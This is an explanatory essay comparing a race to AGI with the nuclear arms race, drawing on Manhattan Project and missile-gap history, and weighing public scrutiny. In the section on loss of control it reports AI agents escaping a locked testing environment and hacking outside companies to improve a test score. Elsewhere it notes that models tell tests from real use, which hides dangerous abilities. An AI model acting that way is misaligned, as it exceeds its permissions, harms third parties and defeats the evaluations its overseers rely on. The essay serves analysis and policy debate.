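# Whether a race to AGI could be as dangerous as the nuclear arms race, and whether public scrutiny would make it safer

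## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and each knows that the others are trying too. Researchers and campaigners have compared this competition with the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, and some of the companies' own leaders have put the risks of AI in the same class as those of nuclear war. Many of these people conclude that the work is too dangerous to leave to the competitors, so a much wider public should follow it and help make it safe.

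In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever builds AGI first may gain a large advantage over everyone else. (Empirical: a forecast.)
2. Rivals who believe this will hurry. (Empirical, and open to observation now.)
3. Hurry lowers safety. (Empirical, and partly open to observation now.)
4. If a disaster follows, it will fall on everyone, including people who had no part in the race. (Empirical: a forecast.)
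5. People outside the companies can make a disaster less likely by watching the work and taking part in it. (Empirical, and often unstated.)

Conclusion: many more people should watch AI progress and take part in making it safe.

The only value judgement is in the word "should". It relies on something like the principle that people exposed to a grave risk deserve a say in it, which few would dispute. The claim that outsiders can help is far less secure. Someone could accept every claim about the race and conclude instead that a government should secretly take over the laboratories, or that the most careful company should try to get well ahead of the rest.

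### The case for the premises

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the fullest academic version of the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They begin with the prospect that AI will speed up its own improvement. Systems that help with AI research would lead to better systems, which would help more, so a country with a slight head start could end up very far ahead. But the political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a rival with superintelligence, and others they cite think espionage would soon wipe out any lead.

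The race could happen even if the doubters are right, because competitors will hurry as long as they believe in the prize. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who fear falling behind might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI altogether.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make AGI less safe because AGI is quicker and easier to build if its makers ignore safety. A race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and it draws money and staff away from that work. It makes American and Chinese researchers less likely to cooperate on safety. It also encourages secrecy, which gives the public less chance to debate the risks, and it tempts programmers to loosen the restraints on their systems. *International AI Safety Report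 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes the same pressure among companies, where one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled this pressure formally in 2013.

One serious reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan assumes the leading country will want to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the current US administration does. They also point out that when several actors can each go ahead alone, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone.

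Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake you, the rivalry may start a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. Being overtaken mainly harms the loser, so the premise about harm to everyone depends on war and loss of control.

### Definitions

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on automated arms production and the risks of new technology, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Almost nobody noticed, and a group of AI researchers coined it again a few years later. AI researchers have never agreed on what would count as AGI. According to Huxiu, OpenAI ties it to economic value, Google DeepMind to a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic to faster scientific research, and the researcher François Chollet to how efficiently a system learns.

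The definition at the start of this section follows Rendall and colleagues and sets a high bar. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Models have advanced a great deal since, but the example shows how much the choice of definition matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standard requiring parity across all abilities will fail a system with a few deep gaps, however strong it is elsewhere.

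When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era" but declined in the same briefing to declare formally that the company had achieved AGI. He called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) treats his remarks as marketing. The vagueness of the term matters in a race because the competitors have no agreed point at which to stop.

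Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. People often confuse it with AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the two by treating generality and level of ability as different dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very capable. The gravest danger in the argument, permanent loss of control, mostly concerns superintelligence, so an argument about a race to AGI depends largely on what might come soon afterwards.

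Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they built. Definitions of this term also vary, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common one in the literature. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the systems must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

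According to an OpenAI disclosure reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's AI agents escaped a locked testing environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. For a while OpenAI was plainly not directing those agents reliably, but the episode falls well short of the outcome that Bengio and colleagues describe. They also set aside a slower route, passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own oversight withers.

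In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. In a technology race, they compete to be first to develop a new technology, whether or not it is a weapon. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, most of them non-military. The race to AGI is therefore a technology race, though it can include an arms race in military AI.

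### What "as dangerous" could mean

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A comparison with nuclear weapons is more useful if it also considers how hard the harm is to reverse, because one danger could be more likely than the other but less severe or easier to reverse.

Probability is the hardest part to estimate. Fortune (2026) reported in September on a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified loss of control as the cause. A disaster from one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on either number. The questions were also about AI in general, so the answers don't show how much of the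 danger comes from racing.

Experts disagree widely about how severe the harm could be. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect the danger in time.

Reversibility should be considered separately because survivors of some catastrophes can rebuild. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the difference between control that people could regain only by accepting extreme losses and control that they could never regain. Permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive in a marginal position it could not escape. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is less likely than a nuclear war could therefore still argue that the AI race is as dangerous as the nuclear arms race because nobody could undo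 the result.

### The 2023 statement

The comparison reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three competing companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

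According to the preamble, experts found it difficult to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted only to "open up discussion", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported.

People now cite the statement for more than it contains. It ranks priorities, but it doesn't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war, and it doesn't mention competition. The signatures are good evidence that leading scientists and executives thought the possible harm was severe and widespread, but not that they thought racing would cause it.

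### The competitors

As of December 2026, the leading companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. Google's main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also train large models. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Huxiu described Chinese models in September as catching up fast. All of these are frontier companies, meaning they train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. There are also smaller frontier companies, such as Thinking Machines and London's Inherent Laboratories. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that their staff were among the 1,134 frontier-company employees who signed an open letter in July 2026 on slowing automated AI development. Two governments stand behind the companies. A US congressional commission called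 in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, while China's intentions are in dispute.

### What outsiders could see or join

Public scrutiny is the examination of AI development by people outside the organizations doing it, through disclosure, outside testing, reports from staff, journalism or research. The argument concludes that there should be more scrutiny but doesn't specify what people should examine. They could examine the models' capabilities, a company's safety practices, the methods and results of safety research, or the decisions to train or release a model.

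Capability is the most familiar of these. Companies publish test scores, and some let outside evaluators run their own tests before a release. Both the public and rivals can use the results to judge how near a dangerous system may be. The results have also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until customers have the model.

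How safely a company works depends on its people and routines, including whether it protects its models from theft, monitors its AI agents and keeps the promises in its own safety policy. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. They add that most efforts of this kind are voluntary, and that poor incident reporting makes it hard to tell how consistently companies carry them out. Outsiders learn about a company's practices through audits, incident reports and employees who speak up, not through its models' test scores.

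Outsiders can take part in safety research as well as observe it. For example, anyone with the skill can try to reproduce or break a published method for catching deception in a model. Popular calls for wider participation usually refer to this kind of work, and many include lawyers, psychologists and philosophers as well as engineers.

Outsiders have the least say in decisions to train or release a model, and the pressure to hurry affects those decisions most directly. The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", concerned these decisions. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, as reported that month (Fortune, 2026). *The Race to AGI*, the campaign group ControlAI's version of the argument, urges citizens to press their elected representatives about the risk of extinction. Both go well beyond a request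 for information. A company can announce a training run months ahead without giving anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

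## What the nuclear record shows about racing, secrecy and public pressure

People who compare the race to AGI with the nuclear arms race often think of two episodes. In the 1940s the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did, and in the late 1950s it hurried to build long-range missiles because it believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead. Both times the rival was doing much less than Americans feared. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, tells both stories, mainly through the physicist Leó Szilárd and the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, as a warning to people who work on AI.

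### The race with Germany

Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction on 12 September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and Szilárd, a Hungarian Jew who had fled Germany, began to fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a warning signed by Einstein. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year.

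Germany had started earlier. Within weeks of war breaking out in September 1939, the German army drafted Werner Heisenberg and other physicists to find out whether a bomb was possible, according to Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*. Gottstein worked at Heisenberg's institute after the war and writes in his defence. By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take so many years that Germany could not build one during the war, and that its enemies probably could not either. The army reviewed the project that winter, decided that a bomb could not come in time to affect the war, and handed the work to a civilian research council. Many accounts date the German decision to a meeting with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942, but *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* describes that meeting as confirming a decision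 the government had already made. Speer kept paying for research on a small reactor. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction when American troops reached it in April 1945.

The reason the Germans stopped is still contentious. The British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, as they heard the news of Hiroshima. According to the historian Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, and Erich Bagge called it absurd to claim that for all of them. Heisenberg gave a more mundane explanation, saying that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Whichever explanation is right, from early 1942 there was no German crash programme to beat, and the Americans did not know this.

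Scientists on both sides cited the enemy's programme to win support for their own. Once the German army lost interest, the German physicists risked losing their exemptions from service at the front. They began to "sell" their research, as *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* puts it, and told officials that the Americans, with far greater resources, were apparently working on nuclear weapons.

Belfield guesses that the mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Nobody can check that, but Walker agrees that without the perceived German threat there would have been no American bomb in the summer of 1945. Einstein later said he would not have lifted a finger had he known the Germans would fail, but his letter probably deserves less of the blame than it gets. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) points out that American interest became serious only in 1941, two years after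 the letter, as the country prepared to enter the war.

The scientists had good reason to fear a Nazi bomb, and Belfield himself calls their choice to start work on one arguably right given what they knew. Their failure to stop is harder to defend. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb programme, and he resigned, the only scientist on the project to do so. Officials threatened him with deportation if he told the others why. One reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had access to the same information. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb ten weeks later.

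### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned of a coming "missile gap". When Ellsberg arrived the next summer at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, he found his colleagues obsessed with one danger, that Soviet missiles might destroy American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate. He worked seventy-hour weeks and chose not to join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect.

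American intelligence estimates of the Soviet force fell as follows.

| When analysts made the estimate | What it covered | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| October 1963 | all first-generation missiles deployed | 4 launchers |

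The first two rows come from an internal review, the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Belfield, following Ellsberg, wrongly attributes the figure of "exactly four" missiles to the estimate of June 1961. That estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), still put the force at 50 to 100 launchers. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force all dissented from that range, and the State Department's chief thought there could be as many as 200. The estimate fell sharply three months later, after analysts had found the first Soviet missile sites they could positively identify. Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50, in a dissent attached to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Ellsberg's figure of four was right, however. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963), analysts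 concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on four launchers at one site. Ellsberg says the United States had about forty missiles in 1961.

Belfield goes too far in writing that the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. The September 1961 estimate describes a Soviet choice to build only a few of a huge, clumsy first missile and press ahead with a better one. US analysts still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and by October 1963 the Soviets had more than a hundred ready for use. The Soviet Union was therefore competing with the United States, but the Americans misjudged its pace by a factor of ten or more.

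American forces grew in response to such forecasts. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* that the general in charge of the nuclear bombers wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force cut the request to 3,000, and McNamara settled on 1,000. He had no idea what the Soviets intended to build over the next seven years, so he planned for what they could build, and they built less. In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, he said the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara came to believe that this surplus spurred the massive Soviet build-up.

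In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) attacked the idea that Americans habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat. He examined 51 forecasts that two defence secretaries gave Congress after the missile gap. The Soviets eventually deployed more than the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases, and more than the top of it in 42. These results contradict the claim that overestimation was the rule. They don't refute McNamara, though, because if the American lead provoked the Soviets into catching up, forecasts that left out that reaction would have been too low.

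Belfield lists other mistaken races. In the mid-1950s, Americans estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the US fleet grew past 2,500. The Soviets built 93 of the bomber in question, the M-4, which could not reach the continental United States. He also mentions that Americans once underestimated the Soviets, expecting them to need a decade to build an atomic bomb when they took four years. When a commenter objected that he had drawn lessons mostly from cases that suited him, Belfield agreed that his essay could not establish an overall pattern.

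### Safety under time pressure

The best-known safety question of the Manhattan Project was whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a fission explosion could get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The heat from that fusion would make neighbouring nuclei fuse, and the reaction might spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project. Hans Bethe, a leading expert on fusion, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. "I didn't believe it from the first minute", he said decades later, in an interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

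Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the full calculation in 1946. They compared the rate at which hot air gains energy when its nuclei fuse with the rate at which it loses energy when its electrons radiate. If the losses are larger at every temperature, a hot patch of air cools down and the reaction dies out. Even with assumptions that favored ignition, they found that losses always exceeded gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but reaching that temperature would take bombs that, in words quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". At that point, electrons would also lose energy to light in another way, which would add to the margin.

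In another version of the story, which the novelist Pearl Buck published after interviewing Compton, he would have called off the test if the calculated chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, since Konopinski and his colleagues concluded only that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because he never corrected her. But the test seems to have gone ahead because the physicists who checked believed, correctly, that ignition was impossible, rather than because they accepted a known risk.

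People in a desperate hurry stopped to check seriously for a danger that would have killed everyone, which is better behaviour than a crude theory of racing would predict. They took less care over ordinary dangers. The army wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened on 17 July 1945. The test took place the day before, and nobody warned the people who lived downwind.

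Bomb physicists could also get important calculations wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. An error that large in the nitrogen calculation would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, although the bombs of 1945 were far below the temperature at which the factor fell that low.

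The missile gap was more directly connected to a near-disaster. As a precaution against a Soviet missile force that turned out to consist of four launchers, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise strike could not catch them all on their runways. The CIA's June 1961 estimate listed this among the reasons Soviet missiles could not simply wipe out the bomber force. On 24 January 1961 one of those aircraft, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. Parker Jones, a weapons safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. Other specialists have thought the margin was wider.

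False alarms continued long after the race to build the first bomb was over. On 9 November 1979 someone at the North American air defence headquarters loaded a training scenario into the live warning system, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the system to report hundreds of nonexistent missiles. A Senate inquiry counted 147 false alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. These episodes came from the later arms race, in which each side kept thousands of weapons ready to fire within minutes, so they are little evidence about the effects of haste in inventing the bomb.

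### Secrecy

Szilárd tried to prevent the race before it began. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it reported that each fission released several neutrons, which made a chain reaction look feasible. The researcher Katja Grace, whose study Hatz summarises, judged Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous at best, though his efforts probably helped bring about later censorship. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

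By then Soviet agents were already at work. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, used a close copy. Belfield credits espionage with letting the Soviets catch up in four years. The historian David Holloway thought they could have caught up unaided by 1951 or 1952, so the spies may have saved them two or three years. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord infers that even a project as closely guarded as Los Alamos could not count on a long lead. This weakens the hope that the leader in AI will pull ahead first and work on safety afterwards.

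Secrecy also hid facts that might have eased the competition. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Army and Navy intelligence officers doubted the high missile estimates, but almost nobody could read the documents that recorded their dissent. Still, Soviet secrecy was the main cause of the missile gap scare. Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages" and hid their locations. American analysts reasoned that a lack of evidence of missile sites did not mean there were none. Better spying, including satellite photographs, finally proved the analysts wrong.

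The most ambitious attempt to end the nuclear race came in 1946. In March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. In June Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a version that added punishments for violators that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. They abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of December, and the plan was never adopted.

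Hatz reports two scholarly explanations for the plan's failure. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Moscow saw the plan as a scheme to make American dominance permanent. A fairer offer might also have failed, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, before any plan existed, and his spies were giving him much of what he needed.

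### The scientists' campaign and the test ban

The campaign for civilian control was the first time outsiders changed American nuclear policy, although many of them had just left the laboratories. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the Manhattan Project travelled to Washington to oppose the bill, briefed senators and journalists, formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, and started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their campaign succeeded, and the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the programme to a civilian commission.

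The victory did not slow the race or bring openness. The civilian commission built about 300 bombs by 1950 and more than 18,000 by 1960. The same act made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and allowed the death penalty for some disclosures. The calculation about igniting the air stayed classified until 1973. When people worried in early 1946 that the Navy's coming tests might set off a chain reaction in the sea, they had to rely on Bethe (1946), who called the concern "very well taken" and set out to examine it in the *Bulletin*.

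The public could measure fallout for itself. Radioactive dust became a common worry after the Castle Bravo test, and in January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 11,000 scientists. That same year, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, including the biologist Barry Commoner and the physician Louise Reiss, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Bomb tests produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body takes up in place of calcium, so a tooth records what a child absorbed while the tooth was forming. The group eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising through the early 1950s.

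The survey's most striking and often quoted result came too late to influence the treaty. It showed that children born in 1963 had some fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. Children keep their baby teeth for six years or more, so nobody could have measured the 1963 group until the end of the decade. Before the treaty, the survey contributed the modest 1961 paper and, probably more important, the interest of tens of thousands of families who had mailed in a tooth and wanted to know the answer.

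The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, watched the decision from inside and gave the protesters most of the credit. The treaty's terms also support that view, since the banned tests included the kind that put strontium in milk.

The timing fits this explanation less well. Protest was already strong when the three powers suspended testing in 1958, but it did not stop the Soviets from resuming in September 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed the situation before the 1963 ban, and Kennedy afterwards put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The American and Soviet governments also wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. A ban on atmospheric tests was easy to check, because instruments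 could detect the tests from thousands of miles away. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they left those tests out.

Kennedy helped shape public opinion on the test ban treaty in the summer of 1963. Letters to Congress at first ran about fifteen to one against a treaty. The White House asked Norman Cousins, an editor who had helped found the anti-testing group SANE, to organise a campaign for it, and by September polls showed around four in five Americans in favour. The Senate approved it by 80 to 19. The protest movement seems to have made a treaty politically attractive and then helped get it ratified. There is much less evidence that it could have forced a treaty on governments that did not want one.

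The Partial Test Ban Treaty worked as a health measure, at least for the countries that signed it, but it did very little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out most of its 1,054 nuclear tests after 1963, underground, where they caused far less public concern.

### Alarm is public pressure too

The public also paid attention to the missile gap, and that attention made things worse. In its internal review, the CIA traced the panic to the effect of Soviet rocket successes on "estimators and policymakers and legislators and the public". Intelligence officers did not publish their estimates, but the administration's critics and defenders still used them in public to compare the missiles the Soviets might one day have with those the United States planned to build. McNamara recalled that an Air Force report leaked to Senator Stuart Symington and from him to Kennedy. Kennedy campaigned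 on the missile gap in 1960 and, in McNamara's view, sincerely believed in it.

Correcting the error publicly was difficult. Early in 1961 McNamara told reporters that the gap, if there was one, favoured the United States, and the Republican leader in the Senate, Everett Dirksen, responded by suggesting a rerun of the election. McNamara recalled settling the matter within three weeks, but that is hard to reconcile with the official estimate that June, which still gave the Soviets more launchers than America had missiles. The missile programme continued anyway. By the time the estimates came down, Congress, the Air Force and the manufacturers all had a stake in it.

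The public could check claims about fallout but not claims about the missile gap. Parents in St. Louis could learn what was in their children's teeth without a security clearance. Voters in 1960 had no way to count Soviet missiles, and they often heard about the danger from people who wanted more missiles. People who fear a technology itself also tend to want less of it, while those who fear that a rival will get ahead tend to want more. An argument for public attention to AI has to account for both fears, since news of a rapid advance in a Chinese laboratory could easily cause the second.

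### What one history can prove

Two cases from the nuclear record are each enough to refute a universal claim about arms races. Germany was a capable rival with a head start, but in 1942 it was not sprinting to build a bomb, so a rival with those advantages is not always racing. Bitter enemies in an arms race can also agree to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963.

The atomic gap and the missile gap are weak evidence of how often states overestimate their rivals. They count for less than two independent observations, because they involve the same country and a military establishment that had grown out of the first episode. Belfield also chose them because they went wrong. An estimate of the rate would also have to include races in which the fear was justified and cases in which nobody raced because everyone underestimated the danger. Belfield said he would like to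 see that study.

The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is only weak evidence about how dangerous it was. If the chance of war was one in three, the world had a 67 percent chance of avoiding it, compared with 99 percent if the chance of war was one in a hundred. Peace was therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower estimate of the risk. The false alarms and the bombs at Goldsboro are better evidence, because they show how many separate things had to go right.

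The largest claims depend on how history might have gone differently. Belfield wonders whether the world would have been readier to control the bomb if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. It might have been, but the bomb could equally have arrived during a different crisis, with no memory of Hiroshima to make anyone cautious. Historians can't settle this from the archives. Scholars also disagree about how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons, so even the firmest findings about the bomb need a further argument before they apply to AGI.

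## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works to see how researchers use the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending an existing treaty to some military use of AI.

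Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. Some cover the years around 1945, when scientists and governments first tried to control the bomb. Others draw on Cold War strategy. Others are about whether AI needs its own international bodies or treaties, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as the model. The newest group, which she found quite optimistic, covers how countries regulate dangerous industries at home, including nuclear power. One idea from this group, "affirmative safety", would require AI developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below a preset threshold.

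Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly. Writers can use theories of deterrence to describe precisely how AI rivals might behave, and they can learn what to avoid from failures such as the Baruch Plan. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because serious people once proposed international ownership of uranium. Even the differences are useful. If methods for inspecting uranium would fail on software, negotiators should know that before they copy them.

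Her selection rules limit what this finding can prove. People who think the comparison is useless will seldom write papers drawing lessons from it, so the 43 works lean towards people who had already found it useful. The works aren't evidence that policies built on the comparison turn out well. Bold thinking can also lead to a race rather than cooperation. The same history that helps people imagine an international monopoly on AI led a congressional commission to ask for a new Manhattan Project.

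### Who builds it, and who would lose by stopping

The US government ran the original Manhattan Project, while private companies are building AGI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are in the private sector, and mentions an estimate that the opportunity is worth $14 quadrillion. He is right to call the figure very uncertain, because it is more than the world would produce in a century at its current rate.

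American officials like the comparison. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that analysts have examined parts of them too little, including the Manhattan Project framing. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas people who invoke the project usually want to develop AI faster.

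Gibbons finds one useful similarity. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A launch kills within half an hour, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when other people use it maliciously.

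The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison on economic grounds. In his Caixin column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026), he criticises Donald Trump's White House for linking its Genesis Mission for AI to the wartime programme. He writes that the link sounds solemn but sanitises AI's origins in the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) blames "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" for driving the technology. He cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

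If Tooze is right, the companies would have a reason to hurry even without a rival, because their investors need the boom to continue. But the nuclear case differs less than he suggests. By 1961 the manufacturers of American missiles had a stake in building more of them, whatever the Soviets did. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat, though it had no shareholders. Private money adds to the pressure to continue, but a government programme can also continue just because it is already under way.

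Private ownership also gives outsiders some ways to put pressure on AI companies that they did not have with Los Alamos in 1944. An AI company can lose customers, or lose staff to a competitor, while Los Alamos had no customers and no competitor that its staff could join.

### One product with many uses

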